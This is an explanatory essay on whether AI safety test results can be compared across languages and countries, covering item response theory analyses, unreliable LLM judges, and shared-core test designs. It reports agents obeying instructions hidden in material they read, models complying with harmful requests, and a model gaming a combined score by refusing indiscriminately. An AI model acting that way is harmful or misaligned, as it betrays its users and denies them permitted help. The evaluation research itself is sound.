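In AI testing, models take the place of pupils, and languages or places take the place of countries. Translating a test directly doesn't guarantee that it measures the same thing in each language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) examined how hard language models found the same questions on school mathematics and academic subjects in different languages. Under one standard statistical model, the correlation between the order of difficulty in one language and the order in another averaged only about 0.47, where 1 would mean an identical order. Safety prompts about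 scams or local crimes probably depend on their setting at least as much as those exam questions do.

### Separating the model from the prompt and the language

Koyejo's study is the most detailed check of whether a translated safety test is the same test in every language. It applies item response theory, a statistical method common in educational testing, to the 1.9 million responses that 61 model configurations gave to MultiJail's prompts in ten languages.

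An attack success rate (ASR) combines several causes of failure in one number. The study estimates them separately:

chance of a safe response = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is the model's general robustness, and δ is how much that robustness changes in a particular language. The opposing terms measure difficulty. β is how hard the prompt is in English, γ is how much harder the language is in general, and τ is any extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. The factor α reflects how sharply the prompt separates robust models from weak ones, and σ converts the result into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50 percent.

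If a model has a robustness of 2 and a prompt has a difficulty of 0.5, with α at 1 and δ at 0, the difference in English is 1.5, which gives an 18 percent chance of an unsafe response. In a language that adds 0.3 to the difficulty, the chance is 23 percent. If the prompt is also unusually hard in that language, with a τ of 1, the chance rises to 45 percent. The model's robustness is 2 throughout, but someone comparing the raw rates would think it had become much less safe.

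Putting the languages on one scale requires some prompts that work alike in all of them. Koyejo's study used a rule of thumb to select the 40 that varied least. The results also depend on the choice of English as the reference. When the researchers used other languages instead, the lists of the 100 largest prompt-specific gaps shared, on average, only a little over half their entries.

These gaps show that the default test was never quite the same everywhere. Translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in the gaps, but a few mistranslations caused extreme cases, such as "hot-wire a car" becoming "warm a car". Native speakers examined 30 of the largest gaps where the translation was perfect and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, for example in prompts that mentioned the FBI or American Social Security numbers. Some prompts were doubtful as safety tests in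 any language. A language model rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, and one asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details.

The 22 configurations that were more vulnerable in English comprise all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. They represent fewer than 22 models, because the study counted each model several times with different randomness settings. Grok's gap between languages is still large, with 22.0 percent unsafe responses in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. Only about 2 percent of Grok's responses showed that it had failed to understand. GPT models, by contrast, were often most vulnerable in Swahili or Javanese. A regulator therefore can't make scores from two countries comparable by applying one correction for language, because the correction that suits one company's models would be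 wrong for another's.

### Whether one ranking could serve everyone

Koyejo's study also used factor analysis, a method for finding the fewest underlying traits that could produce a pattern of results. On MultiJail, the first factor was 7.4 times as large as the second, well above the threshold of 3 the researchers had set for treating safety as one-dimensional. Models that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused the others. On a second benchmark, XSafety, the ratio was 3.3, which the researchers call borderline.

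This is a serious argument against using local tests to choose between models. The bank and the clinic disagreed only because A was better on fraud and B on medicine. If safety were a single trait, the more robust model would tend to be better on both, and changing how the tests are weighted would rarely change the winner. A clinic could then pick from a default ranking and save the money it would have spent on its own tests. The ten frontier models in XL-SafetyBench also ranked in the same order on local and shared attacks. But a ranking doesn't show whether the best model is good enough or which faults its developer should fix.

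MultiJail, however, is meant to contain only requests that a model should refuse. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed a wider set of eight benchmarks, starting with 192 models. A single factor explained 47 percent of the differences between models. Three factors, which the paper calls refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77 percent. Contextual harm may partly reflect the scoring, because the two benchmarks that define it are also the only two scored by matching strings of text. But truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.

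The two studies are compatible if refusing is mostly one trait and giving correct answers is another. If so, a default ranking is a reasonable guide to which model will refuse to help a fraudster, but a poor guide to which will give a parent the right dose. The bank and the clinic could easily rank the same models differently in practice.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email, are even less predictable. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. When users asked for harmful tasks, Grok 4.20 was the least safe model, scoring 0.74 (higher is less safe), while GPT-5.4 scored 0.04. When attackers hid instructions in material the agent read, Grok was the safest at 0.40, and GPT-5.4 followed the hidden instructions in every case. Agreement among the four benchmarks' rankings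 of the models was 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement and unrelated rankings would average 0.25.

That result somewhat exaggerates the disagreement. Ten of the twelve models scored zero on one benchmark, so it could hardly rank them, and two of the benchmarks used only 50 cases per model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated the reliability of a combined safety index from only five models and got 0.25, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.88, so a study that small can settle very little. But the contrast between Grok and GPT-5.4 is far too large to be chance, and an office deploying an agent to read its email should care much more about hidden instructions than about harmful requests from its own staff.

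### Attack success rates that measure different things

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, attack success rates are comparable when the quantities behind them are comparable and the rates measure those quantities accurately.

The first condition covers the mix of harmful requests, what counts as success and how many tries the attacker gets. Two sites with different local threat profiles have different mixes by design, so they fail it. But published comparisons on a shared set of prompts can fail it too. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported a success rate of 89 percent for one attack method and 31 percent for another. The first rate came from picking among 392 responses to each request, and the second came from a single response. A request that works 1 percent of the time has about a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

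A judge that makes different mistakes on different systems breaks the second condition. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both produce unsafe responses half the time, and the judge is 80 percent accurate on each. It misses more unsafe responses from the first system and wrongly flags more safe responses from the second, so the measured rates of unsafe responses are 46 percent for the first and 60 percent for the second.

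Using the same language model as a judge is also not enough to make scores from different places, such as London and Lahore, comparable. In a trial for *AfriGuard* (2026), up to 70 percent of attempts to have a language model judge unsafe material in African languages failed or were blocked. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that rewording a judge's instructions changed its accuracy score by at most 1.5 points in English but by 4.2 in Urdu.

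Default benchmarks also disagree with one another. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took five benchmarks that derive their harm categories from companies' usage policies and applied each one's scoring method to the responses to all five sets of prompts. One benchmark's method labelled 97 percent of the responses to its own prompts unsafe, while another's labelled only 12 percent of the same responses unsafe. Changing the scoring method generally affected the results more than changing the prompts did, but the evidence for this is weak because the study covered only 13 models. *False Floors* (2026) likewise found that changing only the judge changed which model ranked as safest.

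The safest and least safe of the 13 models kept roughly the same places under every combination, while one finance model in the middle moved across nine positions. Comparability also varied by threat. The benchmarks' rankings of the models had an average correlation of 0.84 on fraud, 0.39 on hate, harassment and violence, and 0.29 on privacy. A bank that replaced these benchmarks with its own fraud tests would therefore lose a comparison that works fairly well, while an organisation that did the same for privacy would lose much less.

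### What fragmentation costs

The most measurable loss is in sample size. If the bank tests each model with 80 fraud prompts and 20 medical ones, B will tie with A or beat it about 12 percent of the time, even though B is much worse there. With 1,000 prompts per model, this would almost never happen. Rare failures also take more than 100 prompts to assess. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 138 prompts without a failure should double the odds that the failure rate is 0.5 percent rather than 1 percent, and that 458 should raise those odds tenfold.

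Small samples also produce spurious differences between sites. *False Floors* considered models that were all equally vulnerable to each of 16 attacks, with 139 prompts per attack. Chance alone would make 99.2 percent of pairs of models swap ranks on at least one attack. So if a site's small local test reverses the default ranking, that doesn't yet show that its threats are different.

A test that better distinguishes safe from unsafe systems can partly make up for a small number of trials. Kaur describes a red-teaming procedure that succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of safe ones. One failed attempt with this procedure provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts aimed at a failure that occurs once in a thousand. Local experts might distinguish systems that well, but a high attack success rate wouldn't show it, because a procedure that breaks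 safe and unsafe systems equally often provides no evidence of whether a system is safe.

Separate tests also duplicate work. The four universities in the PLACES project received roughly $16,000 to $22,000 each for finding failures in image generators. Fifty such sites would cost about $800,000 to $1.1 million before staff time, which is little for a large AI company but a lot for fifty separate health ministries. Local testers also miss some of the savings from a shared test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen questions could recover a model's score on several benchmarks, cutting the cost by 97 to 99 percent. They needed many other models' results on the full benchmark to choose those questions, and they note that each new setting would need its own calibration.

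Fragmentation also makes it easier for developers to select flattering results. Suppose a model fails 10 percent of the time everywhere, and twenty sites each test it with 100 prompts. The lowest measured rate will typically be around 5 percent, and the developer can advertise it without saying anything false. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) notes that selective disclosure already affects the evidence from Arena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell point out that where rules such as the EU's AI Act require evaluations without specifying what counts as valid evidence, developers keep a lot of discretion over the prompts, scoring and thresholds behind their claims. A single default test has a different weakness, because every developer knows which test to train for.

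Developers may also feel less pressure to improve. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes how benchmarks reuse fixed test sets to keep results comparable, and how leaderboards encourage competition. A company ranked last on a well-known leaderboard has an obvious reason to improve its model. If a clinic reports that a model failed 17 percent of the clinic's own test, the company can reply that the test was unusually hard, and nobody can check whether a rival would have done better. Small countries and clinics have the most to lose, because they buy too little for a developer to worry about losing their business.

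Competition improves whatever the list measures, which isn't always safety. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that a model can raise its combined score by indiscriminately refusing more requests. Any combined score also depends on a choice of weights, so adopting a global default settles the disagreement between the bank and the clinic in advance.

### Comparable scores on the wrong threats

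Supporters of local priorities reply that comparable scores can still mislead. Chouldechova and colleagues give the absurd example of a test that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Testers could apply that definition identically to every model in every country, but the results would not measure safety.

The bank's case shows how the problem arises even with sensible tests. Under a global default with equal weights, A would score 12.5 percent and B 11.5 percent, so B would be recommended to everyone. If the bank followed that recommendation, its system would score 13.6 percent on the threats it faces, whereas A would score 8.0 percent. The global comparison is fair and its arithmetic is correct, but equal weights don't reflect the bank's threats.

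This reply is strongest where models have different strengths, as they seem to in accuracy and agent tasks. It is weaker for requests that a model should refuse, because the default ranking will often match the local one. It also depends on the local profile being right. If the bank overlooks the main fraud its customers face, its score will be misleading, and nobody is likely to notice without a comparable score from another bank.

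## How much comparability can be kept, and at what price?

A bank that writes its own fraud tests can also run a few hundred tests that other banks run and compare results on those. This is one of four designs that keep some comparability while letting each place set its own priorities. Other fields, including school exams and software security, have long used three of them, and governments have tried the fourth on AI.

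### A shared core with a local module

In this design, every site runs the same core set of prompts and adds a local module for its own threats. Anyone can compare core scores directly across sites. With a little arithmetic, they can also use the core scores to work out how hard each local module is. Exam designers call this linking through common items.

Suppose an evaluator in Lima tests model A and another in Manila tests model B.

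| | Model A in Lima | Model B in Manila |
|---|---|---|
| Core prompts failed | 10% | 20% |
| Local prompts failed | 20% | 20% |
| Log-odds of failure, core | −2.20 | −1.39 |
| Log-odds of failure, local module | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| Extra difficulty of the module | 0.81 | 0 |

The log-odds of a failure rate *p* are ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). Statisticians prefer log-odds to percentages here because a one-point rise from 1 to 2 percent doubles the number of failures, while a one-point rise from 50 to 51 percent hardly changes it.

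Both models failed 20 percent of their local modules, but A is probably safer because its test was harder. Lima's module is about 0.81 harder than the core, which multiplies the odds of failure by 2.25, while Manila's is no harder than the core. B would therefore probably fail about 36 percent of Lima's module, and A only about 10 percent of Manila's.

All this assumes that the core prompts are equally hard in both places, a property that exam designers look for and call measurement invariance. If the core is instead 0.81 harder in Manila, perhaps because of the language, the same four percentages would mean that A and B are equally robust and the two modules are equally hard.

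*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that didn't test the same thing in every country. It comes from a government test in which Canadian annotators judged answers in Cantonese. One of the prompts testing whether a model would help infringe copyright concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The copyright on Eliot's work expired in Canada on 1 January 2016, so helping the user broke no law there and the prompt no longer tested for infringement.

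With only one model per site, evaluators also can't tell whether Lima's module is hard or model A is weak on Peruvian topics. To find out, they can run several models on the core and the module. The module is hard if all of them do worse on it than on the core, but if only A does, A has a local weakness, which is probably what the evaluator in Lima most wants to know. The core and the module also have to test the same ability. For example, a core made up of prompts that a model should refuse can't calibrate a module on drug doses, because refusing and answering correctly seem to be largely separate traits.

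School testing provides the best precedent. PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, has long used common questions to put countries on one scale. When a question is unexpectedly hard or easy for students in one country, statisticians estimate its difficulty there separately, and it no longer helps link that country's results to the common scale. PISA for Development, a version used in poorer countries including Cambodia, Senegal and Zambia, added easier questions but kept enough of the standard ones to report results on the same scale.

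To choose its 40 common prompts, Koyejo's item response study first dropped every prompt that models handled safely less than 5 percent or more than 95 percent of the time, because such prompts do little to distinguish between models. It also allowed for slight variation between languages in those 40.

That first step means the fixed global minimum of tests for catastrophic threats is nearly useless for linking results across sites, because good models should refuse nearly all of those prompts. A shared core therefore also needs ordinary prompts of medium difficulty, which many sites would not otherwise choose to run. Sites also need to share the prompts themselves and not only the categories, because prompts with local details, like those Choi and colleagues wrote for the shared half of XL-SafetyBench, aren't identical items.

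The main burden of keeping results comparable is the number of prompts required. With 100 in each part, the 95 percent range for the extra difficulty of Lima's module runs from about zero to 1.6, which is too wide to be useful. With 400 in each part, it runs from about 0.4 to 1.2. An organisation that can run 1,000 prompts would then use 40 percent of them on the core. That is reasonable for a national regulator, but a lot for a clinic whose pharmacist has to read every answer.

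### A worldwide score adjusted to local conditions

Software security has a less demanding design. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by an international association of security teams called FIRST, rates software flaws from 0 to 10. A flaw's base score is the same worldwide. It depends on how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and how much damage this does to a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each user can then calculate an environmental score that accounts for what matters at their site and what protections they have.

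Under version 3.1 of the system, a flaw that lets anyone on the internet read everything on a server but change nothing typically has a base score of 7.5. A museum whose server holds only opening hours can mark confidentiality as unimportant, which lowers the score to 5.7. A clinic with patient records on its server can mark it as very important, which raises the score to 9.3. Both start from the same published analysis, so neither has to study the flaw again.

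An AI evaluation could work similarly. A central body would publish a model's failure rate on each kind of harm, and each site would apply its own weights, as the bank and the clinic did when choosing between two models. This takes almost no extra work once a site has a local threat profile. But if the central body hasn't tested for jeonse fraud, a housing charity in Seoul could give fraud 90 percent of the weight and still learn nothing about how the model handles jeonse fraud.

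Experience with CVSS also suggests that many people will ignore the local score. The payment card industry's scanning rules, for instance, generally fail any system with a flaw whose base score is 4.0 or higher. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute complained in 2018 that organisations were treating a measure of severity as a measure of risk, and that nobody had properly justified the formula. FIRST responded to this reliance on base scores in version 4.0, which labels each score to show whether it includes local information. An AI benchmark could easily adopt such labels, though they wouldn't make anyone produce a local score.

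Poverty statistics separate the two measures more. In June 2025 the World Bank raised its international line for extreme poverty from $2.15 to $3.00 a day, in dollars adjusted for local prices. The official American line is about $22 a day per person for a family of four. The US government would learn very little about American poverty from the international line, and almost everyone in Malawi would count as poor under the American one. Governments therefore use national lines for their own policies, and the World Bank uses the international line to compare countries.

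An environmental score adjusts a global figure, whereas the World Bank derived its global poverty line from national ones, basing the $3.00 line on the median among low-income countries. A default list of AI harms could similarly start from the threats that appear in many local profiles, which would answer part of the complaint about who wrote the list. It would still need the global minimum.

Keeping figures comparable also means recalculating old results when the method changes. The World Bank's 2025 revision, which used new price data and surveys as well as the new poverty line, added about 125 million people to the number in extreme poverty in 2022, though nobody had become poorer. The Bank could recalculate earlier years from household surveys, but evaluators who changed their shared core would have to run the new prompts on old models, some of which developers will have withdrawn.

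### The same method for different threats

Governments and companies that buy security products use a standard called the Common Criteria. For each type of product, such as a firewall or a passport chip, a document called a protection profile lists the threats the product should withstand, the conditions in which people will use it, and the requirements that follow from these. A licensed laboratory tests the product, and a national body issues a certificate. Firewalls and passport chips face very different threats, but the laboratories follow the same method.

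A local threat profile could serve as the protection profile for an AI system. A hospital in Kano might learn that a health assistant had passed an evaluation by a recognised method against a profile for Hausa-speaking clinics. The hospital could then read the profile to see whether it covered its own concerns. It would know that the assistant and a legal chatbot in Lima had been tested with similar care, but it couldn't compare their failure rates.

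More than 30 countries have agreed to recognise Common Criteria certificates issued by other members, so a manufacturer doesn't have to pay for a new evaluation in each market. Many of these countries issue no certificates of their own. The arrangement would be a useful precedent for countries that can't afford an AI testing laboratory, although they would depend on other countries' tests.

The members have recognized one another's certificates since the late 1990s, but they narrowed this recognition in 2014. They had previously accepted certificates up to the fourth of seven assurance levels. They now generally accept them only up to the second, unless the laboratory used a profile that members had developed together. The countries found that a common method wasn't enough to make them trust one another's more demanding evaluations, so they went back to agreeing on some of the contents.

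Critics also object that evaluations are slow and expensive, that the manufacturer usually chooses and pays the laboratory, and that a certificate covers only one version of a product. The last problem would be worse for AI, because a developer can change a chatbot overnight.

Another criticism is that buyers look at the certificate and overlook the assumptions behind it. In 2002 Microsoft obtained a fourth-level certificate for Windows 2000. Although the system would be used on the internet, the protection profile assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and only casual or accidental attempts to break in. The certificate was accurate, but it was little evidence that the system could withstand a determined attacker. A certificate for an AI system would need to list on its front the main threats considered in the evaluation.

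A country that relies on another country's security certification can also be exposed to flaws the certification missed. In 2017 researchers found that a code library in certified chips from the German manufacturer Infineon produced weak encryption keys. Estonia used the chips in its national identity cards, and the government had to suspend the digital certificates on roughly 750,000 of them.

Governments have begun to write a common method for evaluating AI. Their international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), finished its first guidance in 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators always keep scoring comparable by using the same criteria and graders, but lets them vary the prompts and settings when their purpose requires it. It also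 recommends checking automatic scoring against human judgement on a representative sample.

That division suits local priorities well because it standardizes how answers are judged while leaving the choice of questions open. But the guidance covers the use of existing tests and excludes red teaming, tests of AI agents and the construction of new tests, all of which a local evaluator would need. It also leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice, the question that matters most to anyone with a small budget.

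### Several governments running one test

The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have published three joint exercises. In joint testing, they agree on prompts and methods, divide the work and pool the results, so native speakers check each language without every country having to design its own test.

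The first exercise, in November 2024, was a small pilot in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called, ran the model on two testing platforms and discussed how differences in method affected the results. The other two exercises, both in 2025, were much larger. One tested chat models, and the other tested AI agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for agents. The agent figures below exclude cyberattacks.

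| | Chat models | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Prompts or tasks per language | up to 699 | 156 |
| Average pass rate, better model | 85.1% | about 46% |
| Average pass rate, other model | 73.7% | about 23% |
| Judge and humans disagreed | up to 18.9% | 15% to 41% |

The two columns involve different models and different tests, so they don't show exactly how much less safe agents are.

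For the chat exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Safeguards in most other languages were slightly weaker than in English, and the worst results were within about 10 to 15 points of the English ones. On privacy, however, English scored well below the best of the other languages. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points in some categories, so a Kenyan buyer could have gained much more by choosing the right model than by switching to English.

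These comparisons depended on human labels, which Vij and colleagues used for their results, but most languages had only a few annotators. An LLM judge disagreed with the annotators on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15.0 percent of the Telugu ones, which is as large as the gaps between languages that the exercise was meant to measure. The judge often approved answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

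The scoring was even less reliable for agents. The judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. With 156 tasks, chance alone can move a pass rate of 46 percent by about 8 points either way. The pass rate also mixes safety with competence, because an agent that failed to complete a harmless task didn't pass. In English, that happened in about 30 percent of harmless tasks. Some failures came from the translation, as when translators changed a name in a task but not in the software tool the agent had to use. Seah and colleagues sensibly give more weight to patterns of behaviour than to exact figures.

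Both exercises mainly used translated tests. The chat prompts came from AILuminate, a Japanese set called AnswerCarefully, and an American set of prompt attacks. One model therefore had to answer a question in Telugu about the parentage of somebody in Yokohama, which shows that a Japanese default can be as foreign in Hyderabad as an American one. The institutes concluded that prompts need adapting to each culture, but acknowledged that this makes it hard to keep them equivalent. Joint testing therefore shares the work of keeping tests comparable, but comparability still conflicts with local relevance.

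It also takes a lot of people. The chat report lists 46 contributors and the agent report 70, in each case mostly to test two models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later published exercise as of October 2026. The network has continued to meet. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a gathering in Seoul where members discussed methods and agreed to write more guidance.

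### AILuminate beyond English

MLCommons has attempted something similar with companies and universities as well as governments, and progress has been slow. When it released the French version of AILuminate in February 2025, it promised Chinese and Hindi versions later that year. The Chinese version is a demonstration, and the Hindi version is still in development.

The French results in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* cover only three systems. Mistral Large with an added filter received a grade of Very Good, while Gemma 2 9B and Phi 3.5 Mini received Good. The last two are small open models of the kind MLCommons uses to set its reference, so their grades aren't very informative. Three more systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, qualified for inclusion but are missing because their providers prohibit benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave out the results.

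Of the 15 systems in the Chinese demonstration, three are graded Very Good, ten Good and two Fair. MLCommons withholds their names because the test is unfinished, so a buyer can't use the grades to choose a system. A Good in French and a Good in Chinese may not mean the same failure rate, because the grades are relative to a reference system that may itself be safer in one language than in the other.

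The project is now moving away from translation. MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* describes a pilot set of more than 7,000 prompts that combine text and images, for languages including Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. MLCommons' partners are writing prompts for each culture and adapting the twelve hazard categories to each region. Its *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) gives summer 2026 as the planned date for a first release to researchers. The local prompts and categories should improve coverage, but if the categories differ between regions, MLCommons will also need to keep a set of common prompts to make the regional grades comparable.

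### Kenya's part and the price of independence

Kenya, the network's only African member, shows what a country with a small budget can get from joint testing. In the chat exercise, Kenyan staff labelled the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis for that language. In the agent exercise, they also brought local threats into an international test by writing ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, and the tools needed to run them. These made up about 6 percent of the tasks.

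Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran a model in either exercise. Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments. Nothing in the published reports gives Kenya a right to repeat the test on next year's models. The reports may omit some of Kenya's work, and Kenya may have chosen this division of labour. Canada, a rich country, has no documented model runs either, so poverty can't be the whole explanation.

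Computing power is often a smaller obstacle than people assume. Among the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied, Sunbird AI in Uganda needed only about 20 hours on high-end graphics processors for a speech recognition study. Two South African universities built a collection of more than 115,000 labelled posts using their own computers, some paid cloud services and volunteer annotators. Only these two projects had a high degree of independence, but Adan and colleagues define independence partly as control over one's own resources, so this result partly follows from the definition. The more persuasive finding is that teams that designed a test but did not control the means to run it never had more than partial independence.

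Access to the models is a more persistent problem. Several African teams relied on free credits from the companies whose models they were testing. None of the access programmes that Adan and colleagues examined renews automatically, and the commercial ones don't disclose their rules on what researchers may publish. Evaluators who have to apply to a company for more credits have a reason to soften their criticism of its model. None of the projects had documented access to models before release, so their results came too late to influence the decision to launch.

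Ordinary paid access is usually enough to test whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Hausa, because the evaluator only needs to see the answers. A modest grant to buy access at the normal price might therefore do more for independence than a larger gift of credits. It wouldn't provide early access, which only developers can give, though a government with enough buying power could demand it.

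### A pooled African institute

This is the best argument for the regional institute that Orembo proposes. The institute could negotiate with developers on behalf of many markets, keep a permanent staff and maintain one shared core in widely spoken languages. She would build it on the African Union's existing data policy framework and AI strategy, and give a central role to civil society groups, which often hear about harm before it appears in official records.

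Countries can save money by pooling computing, statistics, legal agreements and the shared core, which cost about the same whether ten countries use them or fifty. Pooling saves less on knowledge of local threats, because somebody still has to find out what happens in each place, whether Kano or Kigali. Without regional centres like those Embrapa runs in Brazil, an African institute could write a continental default that fits its host country best.

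The other difficulty is who controls the institute. If it answers to governments, it may leave out threats that governments pose, and if it depends on company credits, it may be lenient with the companies. Adan and colleagues suggest conditions for joint testing that would also work well as rules for the institute's own members: each leads at least one category of harm, runs models directly, may publish separately and can keep using the datasets and tools it helped to build. Meeting these conditions would make the institute slower and more expensive, but without them it would probably reproduce Kenya's position in the network on a continental scale.

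### What a clinic could do

A small deployer can't wait for any of this. According to AISI's summary of its advice, France's institute for AI evaluation recommends first identifying who will make the decision and which results would change it. Evaluators should then begin with light testing and go further only if they find something.

A clinic in Dakar, for example, might have to choose between two models for answering patients' questions in French. It could use published results to drop any model that often complies with harmful requests, since default rankings are fairly informative about refusals. It could then borrow a medical module from a similar clinic, or write 100 questions about its own three or four worst threats. A nurse who takes two minutes over each answer could judge both models in less than seven hours. Even if one model made no mistakes, 100 questions couldn't rule out a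 failure rate of up to 3 percent, so the clinic should still have someone check answers about doses.

To make its results useful to others, the clinic could add common items sampled from AILuminate's practice prompts, of which MLCommons lists 12,000 public ones per language. But developers can train on public prompts, which would make the common items look easy and the clinic's own module look harder than it is. The clinic should at least publish the number of questions and failures for each threat, instead of a single percentage, so that another clinic can apply its own weights.

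If only one model is available, the comparison has no purpose. Under the French advice, the nurse's seven hours would be better spent finding the kinds of question the assistant gets wrong, so that the clinic can send those to a person.
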